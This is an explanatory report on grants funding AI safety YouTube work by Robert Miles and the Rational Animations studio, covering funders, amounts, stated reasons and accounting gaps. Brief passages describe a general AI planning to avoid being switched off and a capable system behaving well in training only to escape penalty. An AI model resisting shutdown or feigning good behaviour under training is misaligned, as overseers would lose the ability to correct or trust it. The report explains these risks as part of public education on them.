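# Grant funding of AI safety YouTube channels and animation studios

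## Who pays for AI safety videos, and how does a grant reach a channel?

AI safety videos explain to a general audience how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and what researchers are doing to prevent it. Most are free to watch on YouTube. Since 2019, a few philanthropic funders have paid for a good part of this work. The recipients range from one man talking to a camera to an animation studio of about forty people.

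Robert Miles, the best known of the presenters, explained the worry behind the videos in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). AI systems are growing more capable and people are giving them more responsibility, but nobody has a convincing technical argument that current methods produce systems that do what their makers want. Researchers call the match between a system's goals and its makers' goals alignment. Poor alignment matters little while a system is weak or narrow. Miles's example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beats any human at the board game Go. AlphaGo reasons only about the board, so if it pursues the wrong goal, somebody can switch it off and change it. A general system, which can act in the same range of situations as people, could reason about being switched off and plan to avoid it.

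### The two main channels

Miles first explained AI on Computerphile, a computer-science channel that other people run, and opened his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, in 2017. He usually speaks to the camera himself. The channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, according to the AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)*. He told Clearer Thinking that his release schedule is "very sporadic" because he wants each video to be the best one on its subject and often abandons one partway through. He thought video was worth the effort because people tend to credit an idea to a book when they really got it from a video or a summary, so video has more influence than their accounts suggest.

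A founder who goes by the pseudonym Writer started Rational Animations with his girlfriend in February 2021. They wanted to make animated videos about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Writer wrote the scripts, narrated the first videos and did everything else except the animation and graphics. AI became the main subject later. By April 2025, the channel described itself as having a remote team of about 40 and a particular focus on AI safety, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*. It had 351,000 subscribers at the time. On 17 August 2026 it had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million total views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*.

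The channel's lifetime views shouldn't all be credited to the studio, because about a sixth of them come from a video that no AI safety funder paid for. That video, a clip of Conway's Game of Life (a simple mathematical simulation), is the channel's most popular, with 5.5 million views. Writer posted it years before the animated series, on an account that dates from 2011.

### The three funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of several funds within EA Funds, an organisation that pools donations from people in and around effective altruism. It made mostly small grants, often to individuals. A handful of managers made the decisions, and from mid-2021 they took applications at any time instead of in fixed rounds. They also published their reasons for making grants. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers 18 grants worth $982,469, and each manager signed the explanations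 for his or her own cases. The explanations could be frank. Evan Hubinger, for example, called one of his awards "quite marginal" and listed ways it might prove a mistake. But the managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, and by then they had also made public reports optional, so the fund may have supported a project even if no report mentions it.

The LTFF has since closed. *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers decided to step back and thought it right to shut the fund because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. A Transformative AI Fund with full-time managers replaced it in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The new fund received a seed grant of about $1 million, and EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why.

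Open Philanthropy worked on a far larger scale. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore find and assess the grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money.

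Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its growing work for other donors. Those donors had provided more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice as much in 2025 up to that date (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Many outsiders had thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that this was a fair assumption in the early years but is no longer quite true. Grants made before the change keep the old name.

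Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other philanthropy it attracts, and how much money could help. Within a cause, they look for the most impact per dollar. They can measure the lead in people's blood when they fund work on lead poisoning, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative for such risks, so its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. This looser approach covers AI safety videos, and Open Philanthropy funded Rational Animations under a programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Its public notice of one such grant gives the recipient, amount, period, purpose and programme in two sentences. It doesn't give the reasons for the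 decision, as the LTFF does at its most open.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give, and describes itself as a "virtual fund". It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, given through another charity, and he has remained its main donor. In each round, a changing group of evaluators, called Recommenders, state how much they value each extra dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm turns their answers into dollar amounts. SFF calls this the S-process. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, three of them anonymously, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Applicants can wait months for results. Applications for the 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce the results in September.

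SFF publishes its recommended grants in one table. Each row lists the round, donor, organisation, amount, receiving charity and purpose, which is nearly always "general support". The amounts are those the advisers endorsed, and the final payment can differ. When a project has no charitable status of its own, a charity accepts the grant on its behalf. Ashgro, Inc., for example, is listed as the receiving charity for many different projects.

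These three funders are formally separate, but their money and people overlap. In a 2021 report, the LTFF's managers disclosed that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, about two-thirds of the total value of the grants in that report. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the time, worked for Open Philanthropy. She wrote that her views were her own and that an LTFF grant did not indicate anything about the chances of getting one from her employer. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding many of SFF's grants, in a round that SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million, up from an original estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The name on a grant identifies who ran the decision, but it is a less reliable guide to whose money was used or how many independent people judged the project worth funding.

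### What the recipient owes

People use the word "grant" for arrangements that ask quite different things of the person who takes the money.

A personal stipend pays for someone's time. The LTFF gave many of these. Bergal and colleagues describe six months of salary for an author writing a book and eight months for an engineer doing safety research. The recipient is expected to make an honest effort over the period but doesn't have to guarantee a finished product. Past output matters more when the recipient applies for renewal. Adam Gleave, who handled a renewal for the independent researcher Joe Collman, hesitated over how little tangible output there had been. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was risky by nature, but wrote that he would put more weight on concrete output next time. A video maker on a stipend is in much the same position, except that anyone can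 see how many videos they have released.

In a project grant, the funder names the work to be funded. According to Open Philanthropy's notice, its grant to Rational Animations covers animation costs for YouTube videos about AI, its risks, and some related subjects. The studio must spend the money on that purpose and would normally have to ask before using it for something else, but it still chooses its own scripts.

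General support gives an organisation more freedom, because its leaders can spend the money on whatever they think serves the mission. It also makes the spending harder to trace. If an organisation makes videos but also runs a website and a course, a grant listed as "general support" does not show how much went to video.

Under a production contract, a client buys a film, or one stage of it, and the studio must deliver what the client ordered. Rational Animations also sells this kind of work, from storyboarding or editing alone to whole films and scripts. A client has more control over the message than a grant funder, because a client can send a script back, whereas a funder who has made a grant can, formally at least, only turn down the next application. The prospect of that next application may still influence a channel, but how much is harder to know.

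### Why channels do not live on YouTube income

Most YouTube channels that support their makers financially rely on advertising, supplemented by sponsorship and direct payments from viewers. Each of these sources has a drawback for AI safety videos.

YouTube shares advertising revenue with the channel, so income depends on views, at rates that differ widely by country and subject. vidIQ's *R3D ONE Official YouTube Channel Stats* estimates that an unrelated channel earned between $16.32 and $48.95 from 13,945 views on one day in December 2025, or roughly $1.17 to $3.51 per thousand views. These figures come from a model, not payment records, and advertisers might well pay more to reach programmers in rich countries. At those rates, the 34.2 million views that Rational Animations has collected would have earned about $40,000 to $120,000 over the channel's whole existence, or a total of $1,000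 to $3,000 for each of forty people. Even if the true rate were several times higher, advertising would not support a studio of that size.

Advertising money also arrives only after people have watched, while an animator needs a salary and equipment months before there is anything to watch. Two months after starting Rational Animations, Writer obtained a grant from another of the EA Funds, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which he was using for the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator. A presenter with a camera has lower costs but faces a similar gap, because a script can take months of reading and earns nothing during that time.

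Sponsors can pay much more than YouTube does, but they favour channels that publish often and to a predictable audience, which suits a weekly interview podcast more than an occasional animated film. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, a September 2025 analysis for the funding platform Manifund, Austin and Abramovitch found that one such podcast, *Cognitive Revolution*, earned very substantial revenue from sponsorship and views. Most of the AI safety channels and podcasts they looked at were not profitable and relied on donations.

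Viewers can also pay a creator directly through the website Patreon, usually by the month. Miles has relied on this, and in 2021 he told Clearer Thinking that YouTube "is not a source of income for me". But patrons can cancel at any time, and there may be few of them. At the time of that interview, Miles's online discussion group, then open only to patrons, had about a hundred members.

Miles argued for grants not only because of the shortfall in income but also because advertising rewards whatever attracts the most viewers. He said this had harmed science programmes on commercial television, while broadcasters with other sources of money, such as the BBC, can do better. Patreon and the LTFF let him aim for quality. Coefficient Giving makes a related point about philanthropy in general, that many kinds of advocacy are underfunded because their benefits spread too widely for anyone to charge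 for them. For example, if a video leads one viewer into safety research, the channel earns a fraction of a cent from it.

Austin and Abramovitch, by contrast, treat advertising and sponsorship revenue as a good sign because it shows that people want to see the work, and they expect the best channels to pay for themselves eventually. The disagreement is about whether popularity is a good measure of what funders want to achieve. It may be good enough for a podcast with regular sponsors, but it is less reliable for a channel of technical explainers whose most valuable viewers might be a few hundred students choosing a career. Such a channel could still need grants however good its videos are.

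## What did the Long-Term Future Fund pay Robert Miles, and what came of it?

Robert Miles ran his own channel for about two years before a funder supported it, and he paid for the early videos himself. He recalls first asking for a grant in about 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund became his first significant funder in the spring of 2019, when it gave him $39,000. Its later grants were larger and covered more than videos.

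| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $39,000 | Producing video content on AI alignment | Detailed |
| September 2020 | $60,000 | Making videos on AI safety, and giving communication and media support to AI safety organisations | Detailed |
| January 2022 | $82,000 | None in the payout reports | None in the payout reports |
| March 2023 | $54,962 | Additional fellows for the AISafety.info Distillation Fellowship | One line |
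| July 2023 | $121,575 | One-year stipend, contractors and other expenses for communications and outreach | Detailed |

The grants total $302,575, excluding one from March 2023 that wasn't a cost of the channel because it paid for other people's work on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site linked to Miles. Including that grant would bring the total to $357,537.

The fund's payout reports confirm every figure except the $82,000. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers grants paid between August and December of that year and does not name Miles. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) lists grants from January 2022 onward, but the $82,000 is missing there too. Its two anonymous awards dated January 2022 are for $3,000 and $4,129, so neither can be this grant. The grant might be missing because grantees could by then ask the managers to leave a grant out, or because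 of a mistake in compiling a list of well over a hundred awards.

Miles hasn't kept close track of his funding. When Austin and Abramovitch assumed that his work had cost about $1 million in total, he replied that his funding could not possibly add up to that much. He then asked an AI research tool and got an answer of roughly $300,000. That figure fits the four grants, but it is weak confirmation because the tool presumably used the same public lists.

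### The case for the first grant

Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on the online forum LessWrong, explained the first grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report. The fund distributed $875,150 among 21 recipients in that round, and Miles received a little over 4% of it. The published reasons for a grant usually came from the manager most excited about it. Habryka thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, and he tried to describe what had really persuaded him, even where a more conventional argument would have been easier to defend.

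Miles gave three aims in his application. He wanted to show intelligent, technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with fascinating unsolved problems and jobs to fill. He wanted to give people in the field explanations they could share instead of technical documents that nobody would read. He also hoped that making the videos would push him to absorb the research and eventually become a technical researcher. That last aim does not appear in the stated purpose of any later grant.

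Habryka thought channels such as 3Blue1Brown and Khan Academy had shown how well video can explain difficult ideas. Many people were writing about how to improve the long-term future, but Miles was the only one Habryka knew who had put serious effort into learning to make videos. He was also the first skilled person to make videos full time in the community working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). The grant would therefore support a skill that the field otherwise lacked and that other organisations could use. Miles was already helping some of them make videos about their own ideas.

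Habryka cited view counts as evidence of that ability. Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his appearances on Computerphile often passed 100,000, even on abstract subjects such as logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and corrigibility (a system's openness to correction by its makers, a term Miles came up with). The Computerphile numbers are good evidence that a large audience would sit through his explanations. They are weaker evidence about his own channel, because Computerphile had an established audience before he appeared on it, and in 2019 it was still uncertain whether he could build one himself.

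Habryka wrote more about how Miles presented the subject than about how many people watched. Miles treated alignment mainly as a computer science problem, and Habryka was very happy to endorse outreach that told technical people about a problem directly relevant to their profession. He also liked that the videos didn't divide machine-learning researchers into good and bad factions. Miles talked to researchers at places such as DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about which concepts needed better explanations, and kept those explanations accurate instead of chasing views. Habryka did not expect him to act unilaterally, which matters to a funder who cannot approve each script.

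Habryka wanted the videos to interest future researchers, not simply to reach the largest possible audience, so view counts are a poor measure of success by his own standard. He did not estimate how many viewers had entered the field, and at that stage he probably had no good way to do so.

Habryka's only stated doubt was about RAISE, a project that was developing an online course in AI safety. Miles had asked for money in the previous round to make videos with RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of what RAISE was building and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos and help other organisations, but he left Miles free to continue with RAISE if Miles thought that more valuable. Habryka was "pretty confident that this grant is a good idea", and said he was much less sure about some of his other grants in the same round.

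### The renewal and its risks

About a year and a half later, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles $60,000. This was the third-largest of the 12 grants in its *September 2020* (2020) report and about 15% of the total awarded. The grant's stated purpose now included communication and media support for AI safety organisations, which had been a side benefit in 2019.

Habryka saw this mostly as a renewal and repeated his earlier reasoning, adding that average views appeared to have quintupled and that Miles's videos now usually passed 100,000. Part of that increase could have come from old videos, which keep collecting views. But a fivefold rise in eighteen months probably also reflects a larger audience, so the main uncertainty of 2019 had largely gone.

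Habryka also said he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the past year had discovered it through Miles's channel. He cited no survey and was very uncertain about how engaged the viewers were. The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as an introduction, and might be quite different for people who watched a ten-minute video than for people who started reading the research. The guess is useful mainly as a sign of how prominent an informed funder thought Miles had become. Habryka added that the videos were among the best introductions available because they accurately conveyed what the field was about.

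Elsewhere in the same report, Habryka explained why he valued this sort of work so highly. He considered Rohin Shah the outstanding contributor at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He wrote that most of Shah's impact seemed to come from explaining research and building the field, more than from new results, and he considered both activities particularly neglected. He put the chance that he would change his mind about future grants to the Berkeley group at about 20%, but gave no such warning about Miles.

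Habryka thought that if the grant to Miles turned out to be a mistake, the most likely reason would be that AI alignment should not be growing quickly. Rapid growth might make the field harder to coordinate, help bad ideas spread, or bring in too many people without the background or talent to contribute much. He put the probability that growth was harmful at the time at 5% or more.

Habryka trusted Miles to be careful about how he introduced people to the field and to take appropriate action if this kind of outreach turned out to do more harm than good. That offers some protection, because a single presenter can change his message or stop making videos, but it can't do much about the people who have already watched. Habryka also did not describe how Miles would know when to act.

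### Why the later record is thinner

The fund published a page of argument for each of these two grants. In 2021, EA Funds made such reports optional for its grantees. Asya Bergal explained why in a discussion of the change, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, on 2 December. Several people had told the fund that they weren't applying because they did not want a public report. An applicant might worry about future job prospects, for example, or need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. Bergal wanted the LTFF to become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

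The policy put more pressure on institutions than on individuals. According to the announcement, established organisations that refused a public report might slightly reduce their chance of getting a grant. Managers who were uncomfortable making a grant privately with the fund's money could ask to pass the application to private donors or other large funders. The next day, a reader asked whether the fund could at least reveal what types of grant it was making privately. Later reports partly did this by listing many anonymous grants with an amount and a one-line purpose.

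The write-ups also got shorter because the managers had more grants to cover and limited time, as Bergal and colleagues explained in their report on the grants of late 2021. They expected to give most future grants a one-sentence summary and to write more about those that were large or particularly interesting. The March 2023 grant to Miles got one sentence. The payout reports don't explain the $82,000 at all, so nobody outside the fund can tell from them whether the managers looked at his recent output before paying him again.

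### The 2023 grant

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning for the largest grant, one of a few it highlights. Linchuan Zhang wrote the account after the decision, so it is partly a justification in hindsight. The manager who had led the original evaluation reviewed it. The fund's managers warned that the highlighted grants were probably not typical.

The $121,575 grant included a $71,000 stipend for Miles and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. The charity Ashgro administered the money. Besides YouTube videos, the grant covered podcast appearances, help for researchers in communicating their work, an online community for newcomers, and the questions and answers at AISafety.info.

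Zhang's case for the grant resembles Habryka's, though by then Miles had a longer track record. His videos now typically had 100,000 to 200,000 views. The top technical channels on YouTube did far better, but almost no other technical outreach on AI safety had gained as much traction. Zhang had the impression that many researchers were satisfied with how Miles presented their ideas. The fund considered the historical impact of his outreach "surprisingly large", but the account gives no figures for that impact other than views.

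The low price was another argument for the grant. Miles had asked for the $71,000 stipend, and Zhang thought it was substantially less than Miles could have earned elsewhere or than other people with both technical and communication skills were paid. The fund's method for setting stipends did little to correct a modest request. According to Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report, a manager commonly compared the request with about 70% of the applicant's likely industry salary, especially for new and unproven grantees. Managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Miles later concluded that he should have been spending more money and was not good at asking for it. His low cost makes the grant look good in comparisons of value for money, but it was partly a result of his undercharging.

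Zhang and colleagues objected that the work outside YouTube seemed less successful than the videos. It was also hard to judge, because much of it was private help, such as advising researchers on how to explain their results. The manager who led the evaluation still believed that this work alone was significantly more valuable than the weakest projects the fund supported, and so worth paying for. This defence has merit, but it relies on private information, so outsiders can't confirm or dispute it.

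The second objection, which was easier to check, was that Miles had gone a year without releasing a new video on his channel. Since the grant dates from July 2023 and Zhang was writing in 2024, a good part of the grant year must have passed without one. Zhang countered that Miles had just released a very long video reviewing the past year's events in AI and explaining why he had made so little. Miles had not broken any condition of his stipend, but the objection is still relevant to the grant, because the popularity that justified it came from videos he had made years earlier.

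The fund was short of money when it made this award. Its standard for funding rose several times from late 2022 and peaked in about September 2023, and its managers accepted fewer than one in five applications over the eleven months the report covers. Approval in those conditions suggests they ranked Miles well above the borderline despite the gap.

### What Miles made

The grants paid mainly for his time, so nobody can match them neatly to particular videos, but the dates give a rough idea of what the fund got.

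The first grant coincided with growth in the channel's average views from about 20,000 to more than 100,000. Miles released *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, which addresses common objections to the field, in 2020 and *Intro to AI Safety, Remastered*, an 18-minute general introduction, in 2021. Researchers could send either video to a sceptical friend or colleague, which is the use Miles had described to the fund.

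His output then slowed. He had described a sporadic schedule in 2021, and the long gap of 2023 and 2024 was an extreme case of it. The gap was only on his own channel. Public interest in AI was rising fast in early 2023, and days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Miles appeared on Computerphile to talk about his fear of an arms race in AI development, as lethalintelligence recalls in *Curb your AI safety*.

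The community work did continue. By 2024 Habryka considered Miles's online discussion group valuable infrastructure that made the videos more effective by giving curious viewers somewhere to go next. The LTFF also supported the group indirectly through a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that has built or maintained about 15 projects for the field. Habryka supported the grant partly because a member of the nonprofit's team had been very useful in moderating Miles's group. Two other managers who looked closely at the application doubted that it met the fund's standard, but it passed on a vote.

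Less is known about Miles's help to other organisations. Habryka mentioned it in 2019, the fund named it as a purpose in 2020, and Zhang mentioned it again in 2024, but none of them listed the organisations or the resulting videos. The help may have been important, since a researcher who learns to explain an idea well can keep using the skill, but there is no public evidence to judge it by.

### Other money and other channels

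Miles also had income from patrons, and the fund's reports do not separate what each source paid for, so no one can say which of his videos after early 2019 he would have made with Patreon money alone. From March 2019 to the end of the last one-year stipend in mid-2024, the four grants averaged a little under $60,000 a year, including what he paid to contractors. One person could live on that in many places, but it would not have paid for a production team.

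Computerphile further complicates the accounts because people have mostly watched Miles there, on a channel that belongs to other people. In his reply to Austin and Abramovitch, Miles gave the total watch time of his own channel as 773,130 hours, or about 46 million minutes. He estimated another 97 million minutes for his AI videos on Computerphile. On those numbers, Computerphile accounts for about two-thirds of the viewing, though its figure is less certain because it comes from a script that estimates minutes.

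Miles excluded about 22 million of the Computerphile minutes because they came from early videos he had made without funding, which leaves about 75 million that he was prepared to connect with the grants. The connection is plausible, since a stipend gave him time to think about AI safety and prepare to talk about it, but it is weaker than for his own channel. Computerphile's makers filmed and published the videos and supplied much of the audience, and none of the fund's published grant purposes mentions Computerphile by name.

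### Since 2024

Miles kept publishing after the long video of 2024, but slowly. In 2025 he released the almost 24-minute *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)*. In it he returns to the first aim in his 2019 application, which was to tell technically minded young people that the field exists and is hiring.

Miles's emphasis may have shifted since 2019. In a podcast interview with Shapira, a segment on Miles's current focus contrasts technical and political work. Habryka supported him in 2019 partly because Miles treated AI safety as a technical problem and kept it out of politics. That reason applies less well if Miles now spends more of his effort on what governments should do, although governments have also become far more involved in AI since Habryka gave it.

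The July 2023 award is the last known grant to Miles from the LTFF. After Austin and Abramovitch published their analysis in September 2025, he estimated the total at about $300,000, so he probably hadn't received another large grant from the fund by then. The LTFF is now closed, so he would have to apply to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

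## How much did Rational Animations receive, and what did the money pay for?

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $285,000 to Rational Animations, which was then nine months old and had one animator. The total was close to what the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Robert Miles's own work across four grants, but much less than Rational Animations received later.

Open Philanthropy had asked for applications from outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. It gave Rational Animations a further $1,000,000 in May 2023, which Good Ventures also records, and then a two-year grant in February 2024. The stated purpose was always to cover the animation costs of YouTube videos about AI and its risks, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. It didn't specify how many of the videos must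 be about AI.

### Three amounts for one grant

The first two awards are simple to add up. The 2024 grant is not, because its published amount has changed twice.

| Version of the 2024 grant | Euros | Dollars | Open Philanthropy's total for the studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | €2,740,000 | $2,980,355 | $4,265,355 |
| After January 2025 | €1,370,000 | $1,495,355 | $2,780,355 |
| After October 2025 | €1,379,162 | $1,505,355 | $2,790,355 |

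The first amount comes from Open Philanthropy's original notice and the second from Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), which includes a note that the amount changed in January 2025. The studio's grants add up to about $4.27 million using the original amount and $2.79 million using the latest one. Neither funder has published a reason for the change.

The euro amount fell by exactly half, but the dollar amount fell by a round $1,485,000, slightly less than half. The original total looks like the sum of two yearly payments of €1,370,000, one converted at an actual exchange rate and the other at a rounded estimate. If so, Open Philanthropy made the first payment and either cancelled the second or paid it under another heading.

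There are a few possible explanations for the change. Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would stop supporting certain sub-causes, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a list of them, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). Some of the studio's subjects may have been among those sub-causes, but the only link between the two events is their order. The funder might also have been disappointed. In the month the amount changed, Writer apologised to viewers for making fewer technical AI safety videos in 2024 than he had planned.

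A simpler explanation is that the second year's money may have gone to a different legal entity. The US tax authority recognised Rational Animations as a nonprofit in October 2024, three months before the change, and a funder might well prefer to pay the new American charity in dollars. No public notice of such a grant has appeared. But in his apology, Writer also promised to make more videos "on the same budget", which would be odd if he had just lost half of his main grant. The studio still had about 40 people that April.

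### The rest of the money

The other large sum attributed to the studio is $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving many of the fund's grantees unsure whether they would be paid or have to return money they had already received.

In comments from 2022, Writer said the fund had told him to expect word on his application by 20 April. He heard nothing and complained publicly, then confirmed that an e-mail had resolved the matter, without mentioning an amount. By mid-September, he had hired nine animators and had a budget for outside animation studios. The known grants at that point were Open Philanthropy's $285,000 and an earlier one from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which had paid for one animator, so he had probably received new money or was confident that he would.

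The public evidence doesn't establish whether FTX paid the full $400,000 or whether the studio kept it. In another comment, written after he announced a script contest in September 2022, Writer said that the studio had funding "until at least ~ March", presumably March 2023. Open Philanthropy's $1,000,000 came in May 2023, so the studio may have been short of money for a couple of months, and the new grant may partly have made up for missing FTX money.

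For their analysis in September 2025, Austin and Abramovitch counted $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from FTX, then added about 10% for donors they didn't know about, for a total of roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations told them that it had spent more than this and had received $4,395,132 in grants. Austin and Abramovitch published no breakdown of the studio's figure, but it can be checked against the known grants.

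| Assumption | Sum of these grants | Difference from the studio's total |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2024 amount, no FTX money | $4,265,355 | $129,777 unexplained |
| Original 2024 amount, all the FTX money | $4,665,355 | $270,223 too much |
| Latest 2024 amount, no FTX money | $2,790,355 | $1,604,777 unexplained |
| Latest 2024 amount, all the FTX money | $3,190,355 | $1,204,777 unexplained |

If the studio's total is complete, it can't have received both the original 2024 amount and the whole FTX grant, even allowing for changes in the exchange rate. The first row fits best. It would mean that Open Philanthropy paid roughly what it had first announced, in one form or another, and that the studio received and kept little or none of the FTX money. The remaining $130,000 would have to cover the Infrastructure Fund's grant and everything else. But the hiring in 2022 counts somewhat against this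 reading, and a large unannounced gift from a private donor would explain the last row just as well. By its own count, the studio received about $4.4 million, and more than a million dollars of that has no firm public source.

Rational Animations has no known grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made no known award to the studio since its two-year grant of February 2024, which ended in early 2026.

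Some of Rational Animations' income comes from customers. It began taking outside work in March 2024, a month after its last known grant, and has not published what it earns from this. In May 2025 it released a video made in partnership with ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. The announcement doesn't indicate whether ControlAI paid for the video.

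PlainCharity's *RATIONAL ANIMATIONS INC*, which republishes US tax data, lists revenue of $128,000 and assets of $101,000 in the American charity's most recent filing, but doesn't give the year. That revenue would pay for a small fraction of a forty-person studio. The filing may cover only the charity's first months, or most of the money may have gone through another legal entity, which would make sense for a grant in euros.

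The studio has had little internal oversight of its spending. In *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit*, founder Emanuele Ascani, who has usually posted as Writer, advertised for at least two independent board members. All three existing members were employees, and two of them, Ascani and his co-founder Michela Biancini, were a couple, an arrangement he called "not ideal". The new members would approve the budget, review the studio's performance and decide matters in which the staff have a conflict of interest, such as their own pay. The job is unpaid and takes 10 to 30 hours a year. This doesn't suggest that anybody misspent the grants, but while the board consisted of employees, the main outside check on the studio was a funder's decision whether to renew its grant.

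### From script to finished video

By September 2022, scripts cost less than the other parts of making a video. *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) offered $5,000 each for perhaps four scripts of up to 2,500 words about humanity's long-term future, with a possible job for the winners. It also offered $500 to anyone who suggested an existing piece that the studio could use unchanged. Entrants had to give sources for their claims and identify the few points a viewer needs. They also had to write for a very intelligent audience that knew nothing about the subject, and explain things fully instead of simplifying them.

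One reader, William Kiely, doubted that it was wise to spend a lot more on animators than on writers. He had preferred the studio's video about a recent book on longtermism to one about the same book by Kurzgesagt, a much larger channel with presumably more expensive animation, and concluded that the script matters more than the animation. Writer agreed that he was spending far less on scripts, but replied that animation is much more expensive. He expected the writers' share of the budget to rise, though not drastically, and hoped to hire a fact-checker later.

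Kiely had a point, because by the following summer the studio was short of writers. In June 2023, a month after the $1,000,000 grant for animation, Rational Animations had two consistently active scriptwriters. Only one of them, Writer, was working on AI safety, which limited how many AI safety videos the growing team of animators could produce. The studio advertised for another scriptwriter at $50 to $150 an hour, with a limit of ten hours a week for anyone on the top rate. One commenter on the advertisement thought the pictures in a recent video, *The Power of Intelligence*, had often fallen flat in ways that more scriptwriters could have noticed and fixed.

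Specialists help the writers, sometimes informally. In a discussion under a post by Gretta, the new head of communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the studio said it had invited the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to its private chat server. Yudkowsky would share his thoughts there at length, and the writers would condense them into something short enough to animate. In October 2023 the studio also offered readers a bounty for feedback on a screenplay about AI risk.

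Partners can have a larger say. Arthur Frost, one of the studio's writers, wrote the ControlAI script with the organisation's leader, Andrea Miotti. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a long written case for taking extinction risk seriously, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. The finished video asks viewers to support ControlAI. A commenter on *RA x ControlAI video* (2025) regretted this, because viewers who trusted the channel might trust whatever ControlAI did later. Writer accepted that general advice on what to do about AI would have aged better.

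Once a script is ready, artists turn it into a storyboard, a series of drawings that sets what the viewer will see at each moment. Others design the characters and settings, which the studio calls visual development. Animators then produce the animation in a program called Toon Boom Harmony. During editing and compositing, editors combine the separate drawings and effects into finished shots. Narration, music and sound design complete the video. Someone also has to schedule this work across a team that works entirely online.

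By the time of the contest, that narrator was Robert Miles, the best-known presenter supported by the Long-Term Future Fund. Because he also narrated Open Philanthropy's largest known video project, the effects of the two funders' money are harder to separate. A viewer who credits Miles with an explanation may have heard it on his own channel or on Rational Animations.

Writer has explained that both scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback, but the process does miss things. In the ControlAI video, the narrator says that basic principles of computation suggest a large enough AI model could do any intellectual task that humans can do, while the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. The theorem is roughly that a big enough neural network can imitate any reasonable mathematical function as closely as you like. Commenters objected that this is also true of polynomials,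 and even of an enormous table of stored answers, so it is no reason to expect intelligence from any of them. The theorem doesn't address whether a network of practical size can learn from examples and then cope with new cases, which is what matters.

Writer eventually agreed that the critics were broadly right and called it an honest mistake, although the script's main author still disagreed. The studio also claimed in the narration that the founders of every top AI company had spoken out about the risk of extinction. It had written that line before the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as a top company, and did not update it. Outdated claims like this one are hard to avoid when months pass between writing a script and finishing the animation.

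### What one video costs

The studio has not published a cost per video or per minute, but a rough estimate is possible for 2024, when it released eight videos.

The January 2025 video on goal misgeneralisation is a fair example of what the grants paid for. It explains how an AI system can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. The script begins with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar that once helped them survive and have children but is no longer useful. It then describes an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully dodged every obstacle on its way to the right but ignored the coin, because it had learned to go right. The last part imagines a much more capable system that behaves well in training only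 because it has worked out that it would be penalised otherwise.

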